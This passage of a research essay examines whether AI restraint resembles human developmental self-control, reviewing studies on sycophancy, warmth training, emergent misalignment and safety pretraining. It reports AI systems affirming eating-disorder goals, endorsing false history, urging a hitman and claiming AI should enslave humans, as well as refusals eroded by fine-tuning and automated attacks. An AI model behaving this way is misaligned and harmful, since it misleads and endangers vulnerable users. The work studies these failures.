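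The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. OpenAI said the new model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. Besides the posts about psychiatric medication described earlier, *The User Is Always… a Genius!* repeats a Bloomberg report about a user who pretended to have an eating disorder. The user asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger and dizziness, and ChatGPT wrote them.

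OpenAI's test results before the launch had generally looked good. Its safety tests dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, although they also covered questions about suicide and health. None of the tests required before launch tracked sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were working on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. Some expert testers said the model felt "slightly off". The company launched it anyway, because the small group of users who had tried it seemed to like it. That trial could hardly have caught the problem, since it relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks that had probably helped cause it.

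By Sunday OpenAI saw that something was wrong, and it withdrew the update over the next two days. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let behaviour problems block a launch even when it couldn't measure them precisely. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and planned to weight long-term user satisfaction heavily instead. This may help with flattery that people grow tired of, but it would help less with someone who has secretly stopped their medication and remains pleased with the decision for months.

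### Training for warmth

OpenAI changed too much at once to show whether a friendlier manner alone can make a model give way. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this directly in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They took 3,667 chatbot replies from real conversations and had GPT-4o rewrite them in a warmer style, with more empathy and validation but the same facts. They then fine-tuned five models (Llama-8b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b, Llama-70b and GPT-4o) on the rewritten replies. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples.

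The original models gave wrong answers between 4% and 35% of the time, depending on the task. After warmth training, error rates rose by an average of 8.6 percentage points on medical questions, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and other disinformation, and 4.9 on trivia. The gap between the warm and original models also depended on what else the user wrote:

| What the user's message contained | Extra errors by the warm models, in percentage points |
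|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and admiration or deference towards the model | 5.2 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and a false belief | 11.0 |
| The question, a false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The abstract reports a larger rise, of 10 to 30 percentage points, which presumably reflects the harder conditions. The press release, *Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes* (Rocher, Ibrahim and Hafner, 2026), reports this as "between 10 and 30 per cent more mistakes", which confuses percentage points with percentages. The average relative increase was about 60%. The release also gives an example in which a user asks whether Hitler escaped to Argentina and adds that they think he did. The original model answered no. The warm model called the idea an "intriguing piece of history" and claimed that declassified documents supported it.

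To check whether any fine-tuning would have had the same effect, the researchers trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. Those models made about as many errors as the originals or fewer. The warm models also kept nearly all of their general knowledge and mathematical ability, and they refused harmful requests about as often as before.

Getting a historical fact wrong is rarely a serious harm, so the experiment measures restraint only indirectly. But the person in the medication example is also a sad user who wants agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues also found early evidence that, when giving personal advice, warm models are more likely to affirm users when they shouldn't. A company that tested only refusals would have missed the change.

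None of this training explicitly rewarded agreement. The researchers compared only 50 of the rewritten replies with the originals, so some may have softened the facts. However, just asking for warmth in a system prompt produced similar but weaker and less consistent effects. The models therefore seem to have already associated warmth with agreement. They might have learned this from human conversations, or from earlier training on ratings by people who preferred warm replies to correct ones.

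### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Refusals held up in the warmth experiment, but an older study found that they can weaken even when the new training data contains nothing harmful. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used sets of ordinary instructions with helpful answers. They then gave the models 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of the replies from 1 to 5. The table shows how many replies received the worst score.

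| Model and training data | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Alpaca | 5.5% | 31.8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, Dolly | 4.5% | 23.9% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Alpaca | 0.3% | 16.1% |
| Llama-2-7b-Chat, Dolly | 0.6% | 12.1% |

Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten part of their safety training. Another possibility is that a model trained on examples in which the assistant always helps learns to help with everything. Mixing in examples of refusals lowered GPT-3.5's rate of harmful responses after Alpaca training from 31.8% to roughly 20%, still almost four times the rate before that training. Adding 1,000 such examples worked no better than adding 250.

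Both models are long out of date. A 2025 study by Rim and colleagues, which Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) cite in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, found that benign fine-tuning raised harmful response rates by 6.51% in dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. That looks like a smaller effect, but the tests and models differ. Ibrahim and colleagues may have avoided the problem because they deliberately kept refusals at about a sixth of their training conversations. Benign fine-tuning can clearly weaken refusals, but how much probably depends on what the new data contains.

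### Narrow training with broad effects

Training a model to do one thing badly can make it behave badly in other areas too. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming tasks in which the assistant supplied insecure code without saying so. The resulting model also behaved badly in conversations unrelated to programming. It claimed that AI should enslave humans, and it advised a user who was fed up with their husband to consider hiring a hitman. On selected questions, it gave such answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. For the newer GPT-4.1, fine-tuned the same way, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment, where "misaligned" means that a model's behaviour conflicts with human values and its developers' intentions.

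Training on secure code had no such effect. Neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for instance to teach a security class. The code alone therefore can't explain the effect, and Betley and colleagues suspect that it depends on the intent the examples imply.

Models trained on insecure code typically still refused explicitly harmful requests. In the same study, models fine-tuned to comply with such requests did so without becoming broadly misaligned. A model can therefore stop refusing harmful requests but otherwise behave well, or the reverse.

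Later studies disagree about how common the effect is. The 20% figure comes from eight questions that the original team picked because the answers were interesting. Schreiber and Goldstein point out that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o but found it consistently in only two of 12 open models, both with more than 200 billion parameters. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) reports that alignment fell in all four model families it tested. This is consistent with Schreiber and Goldstein's results, because its two open models also had more than 200 billion parameters. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), however, tested eight open models on 13 datasets and found no clear link between the effect and model size. Deception increased more consistently than other bad behaviour. Every model also became less coherent, so the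 damage was not limited to behaviour.

Researchers also disagree about whether developers can avoid the effect by stopping training early. Betley and colleagues doubted it, because misalignment and skill at the task were not cleanly separate in the model they followed. Schreiber and Goldstein found that misalignment usually appeared late. In the cases where it appeared, a model could learn 93% of the task on average before it became measurably misaligned.

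Misaligned models may also recover quickly. Betley and colleagues cite an OpenAI study in which a little further training on good examples, even from an unrelated field, notably reduced the misalignment. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first found that a few good examples removed it almost at once, but this was largely due to differences in reply length. When the researchers evened out the lengths, they could make models misaligned, realign them and make them misaligned again. They consider the phenomenon more brittle than earlier work implied.

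It is also unclear how often this would happen by accident. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) mentions an objection by Minder and colleagues that training only on narrow data is an unrealistic stand-in for full training, and that researchers should mix in ordinary data. The OpenAI study supports them to some extent. At least 75% of the examples had to contain insecure code before the effect appeared, so a company is unlikely to cause it with a handful of bad examples. But inspecting the data may not be enough to rule it out. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* reports that models can become misaligned when trained on number sequences written by a misaligned model, even after researchers remove numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

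### Are chatbots built for engagement?

OpenAI says it trained GPT-4o partly on users' thumbs-up ratings. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked a reply, not that they stayed longer or came back the next day. OpenAI's account therefore supports a narrower claim than the one critics often make, that chatbots flatter people and go along with bad ideas because companies build them to keep people using them.

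The same account mentions "usage patterns", but only among the things OpenAI looks at when it tries a new model on a small group of users. It doesn't name them as a reward signal, though its list of what the rewards take into account ends with "and so on", so it doesn't rule them out.

Engagement could influence a model without being part of the reward. If a company keeps releasing whichever version people use most, its models will gradually acquire the qualities that keep people using them. OpenAI made roughly this kind of selection in April 2025, when it let users' positive response outweigh its testers' doubts. The company hasn't said how much weight it gave usage compared with ratings.

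Most of the other evidence concerns what companies want their products to be like. Ibrahim and colleagues note that OpenAI trains its models to be "engaging" and that Replika and Character.ai design theirs for friendship and romantic intimacy, but we can't tell from this what the training rewards. Rocher and colleagues write that "pressure to build engaging AI remains", but their experiment didn't measure that pressure. Its results weaken the critics' inference. The warm models were trained to imitate friendly replies, without any measure of engagement, and still became more sycophantic, so sycophancy alone can't prove that a company trained for engagement.

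The claim also explains some failures better than others. It could explain why companion bots so readily endorsed the teenagers' plans in Clark's study. It explains much less well why chatbots answered factual questions about the lethality of suicide methods, or why therapy chatbots closed the subject when a teenager mentioned self-injury. Commercial pressure might lead a company to neglect such faults, but that is different from training for them. Evidence that a company had used time spent or return visits as a reward would directly support the stronger claim, as would a comparison of two models that differed only in whether their training included such a reward.

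### What easy loss implies

The objective view predicts that later training can remove restraint, and in these cases it did, often without anyone intending it. The results are harder to explain if training changes only the behavior it targets. Nobody trained the warm models to agree about Hitler or the coding models to recommend murder. The changes seem to have spread through associations the models had learned earlier. Betley and colleagues found emergent misalignment in a base model too, so those associations don't have to come from post-training. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that a model's internal activity before narrow training could help predict how aligned its answers would be afterwards.

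What a model learned earlier therefore affects how it loses restraint. The developmental view is a stronger claim, that later abilities depend on earlier ones, and none of these experiments tested it.

People often lose restraint too, so the ease with which models lose it is not strong evidence against the developmental view. Ibrahim and colleagues cite research showing that people soften hard truths and tell white lies to protect a relationship. They add that being blunt is harder with a struggling friend or a powerful boss. In the die-roll experiment by Köbis and colleagues, some people told an agent to cheat as much as possible for small sums of money. It would be odd to conclude that those people had never developed a sense of honesty.

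The comparison with people holds only roughly, because a boss or a bonus gives someone a new reason to act, while fine-tuning changes the model itself. Fine-tuning is perhaps more like spending years in a workplace where everyone cuts corners. Asking for warmth in a system prompt is closer to giving a person a new incentive, and it also made models less accurate.

The speed of the change is a bigger problem for the view that current models have developed restraint. In one of Schreiber and Goldstein's runs, DeepSeek-V3.1 showed almost no misalignment for the first 8 of 40 training steps, then deteriorated sharply. If a model's other abilities had been built on its restraint, removing the restraint so quickly should have damaged them badly. Minai and Aydin and colleagues could accept this, since they already consider current models' restraint superficial.

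Their proposal predicts that values learned early would better survive the same later training. Two results give this prediction little support. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models with better initial alignment lost more of it, though this may be partly because they had more to lose. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes an experiment by Tice and colleagues with four versions of the pretraining data. Narrow fine-tuning produced emergent misalignment in all four cases, including the one with the least misalignment beforehand. Better pretraining data may still have weakened the effect, but a count of affected models doesn't measure its strength.

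## Why is restraint called a developmental achievement in people, and can the term apply to a model?

The idea that restraint develops in stages comes from research on children and from psychotherapy. After decades of studying children's self-control, psychologists know a fair amount about how it grows and what it predicts. Psychoanalysts go further and claim that people learn limits by bearing frustration within a close relationship. Some of them conclude that a chatbot can't learn limits this way.

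### Stopping a ready response

Psychologists use two overlapping terms for the restraint that people develop. Inhibitory control includes the ability to stop a prepared response, such as grabbing a toy. Effortful control, as *Childhood Self-Control and Unemployment Throughout the Life Span* defines it, means suppressing a dominant response so that a weaker one can take its place. A child who wants to snatch a toy but asks for a turn instead is using effortful control. A chatbot's flat refusal resembles simply stopping a response, while limit-setting and safe completion also require a better reply to replace the first one.

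Neither ability appears at a fixed age. The same paper links effortful control to improvements in attention over the first several years of life, and researchers choose tasks to suit the child's age. With older children, many use a stop task, in which the child responds as quickly as possible to a series of prompts but must hold back when an occasional signal appears.

Heikamp, Trommsdorff and colleagues (2013), in *Kindergarten children's attachment security, inhibitory control, and the internalization of rules*, gave this task to 82 German kindergarten children. Those with better inhibitory control tended to be more securely attached to their mothers. They had also internalised rules better: they regulated their own behaviour, minded when others broke rules, owned up and tried to make amends. Attachment was linked to internalised rules indirectly, through inhibitory control, which is the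 kind of chain the developmental view describes. However, mothers rated both attachment and internalised rules, so a mother who saw her child favourably could have raised both scores. Correlations among 82 children also can't show which came first.

### Compliance with and without supervision

Children who can restrain themselves may still do so only when supervised. The developmental psychologist Grazyna Kochanska calls this situational compliance and distinguishes it from committed compliance, which continues without supervision. *Maternal Psychological Problems During Pregnancy and Child Externalizing Problems* describes a test based on her work with three-year-olds. A parent forbids the child to touch some attractive toys for two minutes. For another two minutes, the child may play with a dull teddy bear but still not with the other toys.

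Coders classify the child's behaviour every 20 seconds. They record committed compliance if the child seems to embrace the parent's wishes wholeheartedly, makes no attempt to touch the toys and needs no prompting. They record situational compliance if the child obeys but needs regular prompting or finds it hard. Because the parent is there to prompt, this version doesn't directly show what the child would do alone.

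A child's behavior is also an unreliable guide to their motive, as *Parenting behaviors that shape child compliance* acknowledges. *Adultcentrism in the moral instruction of Di Zi Gui*, a paper about a traditional Chinese text of rules for children, notes that a child may obey to avoid punishment, to avoid feeling ashamed, or because they understand the reason for the rule. Either shame or understanding could keep a child away from the toys when no one else is in the room. But only understanding would help much if the rule didn't fit the situation, for instance if a younger child were choking on one of the toys.

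Rewards seem to play a large part at the start. *Rethinking Norm Psychology* argues that compliance in infancy and early childhood depends on general processes of categorisation and reinforcement learning. Young children learn that many different movements count as "giving" and that giving often earns a hug, much as they learn that reaching often gets them a toy. They can also learn by watching another child get a hug for giving something.

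If this is right, training by reward is an early part of human development, and "trained" and "developed" differ less than they seem to. A defender of the developmental view can accept this and say that children later add something to what those early rewards taught them. The defender then has to explain what children add, and why further training couldn't add it to a model.

Even infants respond differently to different kinds of prohibition. In *Mothers' Insistence when Prohibiting Infants from Harming Others in Everyday Interactions*, they complied at once 59% of the time when told not to harm someone else, compared with 42% for prohibitions about their own safety and 46% for those about practical matters. Older infants did not comply significantly more often than younger ones. The infants may have been responding partly to their mothers' tone, so the figures don't show that they understood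 harm.

### What early self-control predicts

*A gradient of childhood self-control predicts health, wealth, and public safety* (Moffitt, Arseneault and colleagues, 2011) provides some of the best-known evidence that early self-control matters. It draws on a study of 1,037 children born in Dunedin, New Zealand, in 1972 and 1973. At age 32, 96% of the surviving members took part. According to Duke University's press summary (2011), teachers, parents, observers and the participants had rated signs of poor self-control, including acting before thinking, difficulty waiting for a turn and low frustration tolerance.

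Children with less self-control grew up to have worse health, more dependence on drugs or alcohol, more money problems and more criminal convictions, even after researchers accounted for IQ and social class. The pattern held across the whole range, so children with average self-control did worse than those with a lot of it. People whose self-control later improved did better than their childhood scores predicted.

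The researchers also studied about 500 pairs of non-identical British twins. At 12, the twin who had less self-control at age five was more likely to smoke, do badly at school and behave antisocially. Family income and shared home life can't explain this difference, but non-identical twins differ genetically, and parents may treat them differently.

The marshmallow test has held up less well. In the original studies, children at a Stanford University preschool could eat a treat at once or wait for a bigger one. Shoda, Mischel and Peake reported in 1990 that children who had waited longer later did better on the SAT, an American university entrance test. The correlation was 0.57 for mathematics and 0.42 for verbal skills, but the sample was only 35 children.

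*Revisiting the Marshmallow Test* (Watts, Duncan and Quan, 2018) looked for the same link in 918 American children who had taken a seven-minute version of the test at age four and a half. It focused on the 552 whose mothers had no college degree, partly because fewer of these children reached the time limit. The table shows the expected difference in school achievement, in standard deviations, for a child who waited one standard deviation (about three minutes) longer.

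| What the researchers adjusted for | Achievement in first grade | Achievement at age 15 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Family background, early ability and home environment | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| All of these, plus other abilities and behaviour at four and a half | 0.05 | 0.05 |

The figures in the last row are too small to distinguish from zero. After adjustment for background, most of the remaining association at age 15 came from the difference between children who couldn't wait 20 seconds and everyone else. Children who waited the full seven minutes had no clear advantage over those who waited one. Longer waits didn't predict fewer behaviour problems, even before adjustment.

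The two research programmes measured different things. Moffitt and colleagues combined many people's judgements over several years of childhood, which should give a more stable measure than one short test that 45% of the main group completed. The adjustments in the last row of the table may also go too far, since general ability at age four and a half could be part of self-control.

Watts, quoted in Association for Psychological Science's *A New Approach to the Marshmallow Test Yields Complicated Findings*, expected that teaching children to delay gratification without changing their broader cognitive and behavioural abilities would do very little for them later. This fits the idea that restraint grows along with other abilities, but it also fits the idea that waiting for a marshmallow mostly reflects a child's circumstances. Ng‐Knight and Schoon (2016), in *Disentangling the Influence of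 Socioeconomic Risks on Children's Early Self‐Control*, studied 18,552 British children and found that several kinds of disadvantage, including low parental education, were each linked to weaker self-control.

All this evidence is only indirectly about restraint from harm. A child who waits gets more to eat, so a simple reward-maximiser with enough patience would wait too. The Dunedin study looked at criminal convictions, which are closer to harm, but it doesn't show how the children acquired their self-control.

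### Learning limits through frustration

Psychodynamic therapists, whose tradition began with Freud, have an account of how people acquire restraint. A baby depends on a carer who usually, but not always, provides what it wants. Donald Winnicott, a British paediatrician and psychoanalyst, thought that these small failures, if manageable, help children become independent. Heinz Kohut called the same sort of experience "optimal frustration". The American Psychoanalytic Association says in its advice column that such disappointments teach us that other people have their own perspectives. It describes a chatbot, by contrast, as "mirroring without limit".

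In this account, therapy repeats some of that work. Govrin (2025) points out in *Beyond the black box* that sessions end on time, cost money and aren't available in the middle of the night. Patients may be disappointed or angry about this, often in ways that echo their early relationships. When they work through those feelings with a therapist who stays reliable, they learn to tolerate frustration.

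Govrin describes Rebecca, a 29-year-old graphic designer who came to him after her fourth failed relationship. She copied his appearance and speech and bombarded him with gifts and emails. He noticed that he was withdrawing and growing foggy in sessions, and took this as a sign of what she was doing to the space between them. The breakthrough came when he told her that they were both struggling to remain separate people. She gradually began to experience him as connected to her but distinct.

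He then imagines Rebecca with an AI therapist. It would welcome her compliments, answer at any hour and never feel crowded, so nothing would challenge her wish to merge with it. Govrin argues that algorithms have no body, no feelings to alert them and no developmental history of attachment, and he calls their limitations "structural rather than technical".

The first half of Rebecca's story happened, but Govrin admits that the second half is hypothetical and may reflect a lack of imagination, and that his profession could bias him. He also allows that advances such as embodied AI might overcome some of the structural limitations, which makes it hard to see why those limitations aren't technical.

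Some of the features Govrin criticises, such as a chatbot's constant availability, are product decisions. A company could make its chatbot end a session after 50 minutes and stay closed until the following week. Govrin could reply that a timer isn't another person with needs of their own, and that patients would know the difference. But then his objection would depend on who the patient thinks is behind the limit, and constant availability would be secondary.

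Govrin's argument from logic is weaker. He relies on the psychoanalyst Ignacio Matte-Blanco, who held that the unconscious treats a relation as identical to its reverse, so that if John is Peter's father, Peter is also John's father. Govrin concludes that algorithms can't reproduce such thinking because they follow classical logic. But the text a program writes doesn't have to follow the same logic as the program. A program that runs on ordinary arithmetic can write a story in which a son is his father's father, although that wouldn't prove that the program had an unconscious.

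Other psychoanalysts are more open to the technology. In *Artificial intelligence and psychoanalysis*, Rabeyron (2025) agrees that a chatbot's constant availability removes the alternation of presence and absence, and that its instant replies leave no room for silence. But he notes that someone having a panic attack can reach a chatbot when no therapist is free. He adds that people can play and create alone, for example by painting, so some psychological work may not need another person. He suggests treating such systems as a "therapeutic artifact", something between a tool and a clinician, but warns that they may isolate people further.

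### Is the failure "ontological rather than technical"?

*LLM-Based Chatbots and the Suicidal Crisis*, a preprint posted in August 2026, describes a suicidal crisis as a state in which pain spreads until it seems to be the whole of life and the person loses the sense that anything could change. In that state, someone may experience a chatbot as the only one who understands them. The preprint calls this "relational hallucination" and argues that a reminder such as "this is only a program" can't correct it.

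The preprint also distinguishes a person's request from the demand behind it. Someone who asks about a method of suicide may really be asking whether anyone will notice their suffering. A therapist can use their own emotional reaction and their history with the patient to respond to that need. The preprint says a chatbot can respond only to the request. It calls this failure "ontological rather than technical", meaning that it follows from what a chatbot is and that better guardrails or more training data won't solve it.

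The preprint is not peer-reviewed and reports no new data. Its cases come largely from news reports and lawsuits, and some details are allegations. Its claim that a chatbot can respond only to what the user says also conflicts with evidence from the crisis tests. GPT-4o-mini could recognise indirect messages when asked, and Ash worked out one user's private code.

The failure rates also count against the word "ontological". The five models that Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues tested are all language models, yet the worst gave harmful replies about ten times as often as the best. What the models have in common can't explain that difference, so engineering must affect how often a model causes this kind of harm. A supporter of the preprint could answer that a harmless reply still isn't care. That is a reasonable position on therapy, but anyone who takes it has dropped the claim that a model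 can't learn to withhold something dangerous.

The preprint's practical proposals also depend on chatbots having some technical competence. It would bar chatbots from supporting people in acute suicidal crisis and require chatbots to redirect them to qualified help. A chatbot can do that only if it can recognise a crisis, at least roughly.

The preprint mentions evidence that chatbots sometimes help lonely people connect with others, but says those users weren't in the state it describes. Any good result could easily be explained away like this unless researchers identify the vulnerable users before seeing how they fared. The preprint suggests identifying them by a collapsed sense of time and sweeping descriptions of oneself. It predicts that people who show these signs will become more attached to chatbots, and that warnings will barely weaken the attachment in those at highest risk. Both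 predictions are about users, so confirming them wouldn't show whether a model has restraint.

### Could another route lead to the same conduct?

Even if the psychodynamic account is entirely right about people, it shows only that a model lacks the human route to restraint, since a model has had no carer and, as far as anyone can tell, has borne no frustration. A model might still come to behave the same way by another route, unless the human route is the only possible one. Govrin and the preprint give reasons to think that models differ from people, but those reasons don't establish that no other route is possible.

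Govrin comes closest with Rebecca, because he learned something about her from his discomfort that he might otherwise have missed. A model would have to get that information another way. That might be possible in her case, since the gifts, the emails and the imitation were all observable, but it would be harder with a patient who gave no outward sign.

How restraint is acquired matters because it determines what happens in cases nobody foresaw. A child who fears punishment and a child who understands the rule may behave identically while a parent is watching. Similarly, two models could pass the same safety tests, one because it has learned to avoid certain phrases and the other because it can work out who might get hurt.

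Two hypothetical models could each fail in 1% of familiar cases, while one fails in 2% of cases unlike anything in the tests and the other in 60%. They would score the same on a test made up of familiar cases. If 5% of real conversations were unfamiliar, their overall failure rates would be about 1% and 4%.

This reply gives the developmental view a testable claim. It also changes the view, because a history of frustration now matters only for its lasting effects. If some other kind of training left a model able to handle unforeseen cases as well as a thoughtful adult, the reply would give no reason to deny that the model had restraint. The die-roll experiment also showed that human development does not guarantee good conduct.

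### Which parts could be tested in a model?

Psychologists mostly measure behaviour in children, so many of their measures have a possible counterpart in a model. The tests below are suggestions, and none would be an exact equivalent.

| In people | Possible test in a model |
|---|---|
| Inhibitory control | Find a reply that the model is very likely to give, forbid it, and measure how often the model still gives it |
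| Effortful control | Check whether the model replaces that reply with something safe and useful |
| Committed compliance | Remove reminders and signs of supervision, and see whether the model still keeps the rule |
| Internalised rules | See whether the model admits its own mistakes and tries to repair them without prompting |
| Later abilities that depend on earlier ones | Weaken the model's ability to recognise distress, and see whether its restraint weakens too |
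| Tolerance of frustration | Block the model's attempts at a task repeatedly, and see whether it starts breaking rules |
| Felt frustration | No accepted test at present |

Inhibitory control might be easier to measure in a model than in a child. Researchers can ask a model the same question hundreds of times, without the rule that tells it to withhold a reply, and calculate how dominant that reply is. A child would remember the previous attempts.

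Some existing results resemble the test for committed compliance. Claude, for example, was far more restrained in its app than through the API when asked the riskiest questions about suicide. In a child, behaviour that depended so heavily on the surroundings would look like situational compliance. But an app's system prompt can contain information about the users as well as a reminder of the rules, so a proper test would keep that information the same and remove only the reminder.

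The test of dependence matters most to the developmental view, because a model could pass the other tests even if none of its abilities depended on earlier ones.

The psychodynamic account requires felt frustration as well as the behaviour. The Dunedin researchers rated low frustration tolerance largely from outward behaviour, and such a rating could be adapted for a model that keeps failing at a task. We have good grounds for inferring a feeling from children's behaviour, since they have bodies like ours and cry with frustration long before they can describe it. A model has learned from many human descriptions of frustration, so it could write "I'm frustrated" whether or not it felt anything.

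## Does it matter when in training a model learns to hold back?

If restraint builds on earlier abilities, two models that get the same training in a different order should end up behaving differently. Testing this is expensive because researchers have to pretrain several models from scratch, but a few groups have run similar tests on small models. To interpret their results, it helps to know how often a model refuses before anyone has trained it to refuse.

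### Refusals in base models

*Base LLMs refuse too* (2024) tested three base models: Qwen 1.5 with 0.5 billion parameters, LLaMA 1 with 7 billion and Gemma 2 with 9 billion. Each received 100 harmful requests, laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant. A reply counted as a refusal if it contained an opening such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and their chat versions refused 90%. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models weren't refusing at random.

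One explanation is that pretraining text now contains chatbots' replies. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and people have since posted many of its answers online. Some developers also filter or add to this text themselves. Google filtered unsafe material out of Gemma 2's pretraining data. Qwen 2, a later model than the one tested, was pretrained on data that included instructions and text written by earlier Qwen models. LLaMA 1 doesn't fit this explanation well, because it refused about half of the harmful requests even though its web text dates from before ChatGPT's release.

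LLaMA 1's refusals were often short and blunt, and some were claims not to understand the request or not to know how to carry it out. People often write "Sorry, I don't know how to" online, so a model could pick up the phrase without learning much about harm. If the claim is true, the refusal isn't restraint, because restraint requires the ability to carry out the request.

Refusal rates also depend heavily on the prompt. In a follow-up check reported in the discussion below the post, Pythia 12B, an older base model, refused 13% of harmful requests after a plain prompt. It refused all of them when the prompt described a helpful and polite assistant, although many of those refusals were also claims of incompetence. One commenter suggested that a base model would predict fewer scruples from a "henchman" than from an "assistant". The 48% therefore partly reflects how the models predict an assistant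 would behave.

For Qwen and Gemma, post-training seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already existed in the base models. The researchers found a pattern of internal activity in the chat models that distinguished harmful from harmless requests. Adding this pattern to the base models made them refuse much more often, and removing it almost eliminated refusals. Removing it from LLaMA 1's base model did not have this effect.

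The preference-training formula implies that a model that already refuses 48% of harmful requests needs a smaller reward to reach 90% than one that starts from 1%. But a large enough reward could produce later restraint without the earlier refusals, so the formula doesn't show that later restraint depends on them.

### Safety data in pretraining

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) changed the text a model is trained on before it becomes an assistant. They scored web text for harm from 0 (safe) to 5. Another language model rewrote text that scored 1 to 3 to explain the danger or the history. For example, a page showing an old postcard of a lynching became a conversation in which a parent explains racism to a child. The researchers turned the most harmful text into dialogues in which an assistant refuses a request and explains why, then rewrote those dialogues as moral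 lessons in the style of web articles.

They also inserted a warning tag at random points in unsafe text. When the finished model writes, a search procedure can look one step ahead and drop the half of the possible continuations most likely to lead to the tag.

The models had 1.7 billion parameters. A base model trained on ordinary web text complied with 44% of harmful prompts, and one trained on the safety data complied with 11%. The researchers then trained all the models to be assistants, using the same kind of training, which included examples of refusals. After that, the models looked about equally safe, with failure rates that the paper calls near zero.

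The difference reappeared after further training on harmless school maths problems. The ordinary model then complied with 38.8% of harmful requests and the safety-pretrained model with 8.4%. The paper reports that the ordinary model's rate nearly quadrupled, so it had presumably been about 10% before. A company that tested the finished assistants only before this further training would have missed most of the benefit of safer pretraining.

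The researchers also added the types of data one at a time and measured compliance after the maths training:

| Pretraining data | Harmful requests answered |
|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, plus refusal dialogues | 25.1% |
| The same, plus moral lessons | 20.0% |

Removing all harmful text from the training data made the model less safe than leaving it in. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it. This fits the developmental idea that a model must recognise danger before it can hold back. It also fits the objective view, because training on safe text alone doesn't cover dangerous requests.

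The moral lessons lowered the rate by 5.1 points, compared with 8.5 for the refusals and 10.2 for the rewritten text, although the paper credits the lessons with the largest gain. The researchers added the lessons last, when there was less left to improve, so the lessons might lower the rate more on their own.

The rest of the drop, from 20.0% to 8.4%, appears to come from the warning tag and the search that uses it. A model that saw the tag only during fine-tuning complied about 30% of the time after the maths training, compared with about 8% for one that saw it in pretraining. The difference may be due to timing, but it may also be due to the amount of tagged text, since the model that saw the tag in pretraining saw far more of it. The other model had ordinary pretraining, so it seems to have missed the rewritten text and the early refusals as well.

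Maini and colleagues compare their method to raising children, who learn first in protected settings and later encounter violence and injustice with guidance. Their models had no such stages, because the researchers mixed in the safety data from the start. The experiment shows that safety data in pretraining can make restraint last longer, but not that the order of the data mattered.

### Starting sooner or later

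Several of the same researchers then varied the timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?* (Sam, Goyal and colleagues, 2026). They again trained models with 1.7 billion parameters, each on 600 billion tokens. They introduced the safety data to one model at the start, to another after 20% of the tokens and to a third after 60%. Until then, each model was trained only on safe text, and a fourth was trained only on safe text throughout.

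The best starting point depended on how the model generated its answers:

| When the researchers tested the models | Safest start, ordinary generation | Safest start, search that avoids the tag |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After training as an assistant | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After further training on maths | About 20% | 0% |
| Under automated attack | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

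The automated attack searches for a string of text that makes the model comply when added to a harmful request.

An earlier start also meant more safety data. The model that started at 0% could see safety data throughout all 600 billion tokens of training, compared with 480 billion for a start at 20% and 240 billion for a start at 60%. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this but point out that more safety data didn't consistently make a model safer. With ordinary generation, the models that started later often did better despite seeing less of it.

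A "more is better" explanation therefore fails, but the amount could still matter. Perhaps 480 billion tokens of the mixture is close to ideal and 600 billion is too much. A model may also retain recent training better, which would favour a late start for reasons unrelated to development. To rule out both explanations, researchers would need to train every model on the same texts and change only their order.

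The researchers' explanation resembles the developmental view. They suggest that a model may need a basic grasp of language and the world before it can learn safety properly, and that lessons given too early may teach it only shallow rules. They have not tested this. If they are right, that would support teaching in stages but weaken the case for Aydin and colleagues' proposal to build values in from the first token.

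The study also tested how well a simple classifier could tell safe from harmful text using a model's internal activity. The classifier did best with models that had received the safety data from the start, especially when the data included the warning tag. Those models weren't the most restrained in ordinary generation, but they did best in most tests when the search procedure used the tag to choose among possible answers. Recognising danger seems to have helped mainly when something made the model act on it. Similarly, some chatbots in the crisis tests could label a message correctly but still answered it badly.

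### Examples of how AI systems behave

Pretraining text also contains many stories and articles about AI. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model behaves worse after being trained on text about badly behaved AI systems. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens of web text, then on 50 billion tokens of higher-quality text in a stage called midtraining. One model was trained on the unfiltered text, and another on a version with most discussion of AI removed. Two more were trained on the unfiltered text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, that described AI systems behaving either well or badly in high-stakes situations.

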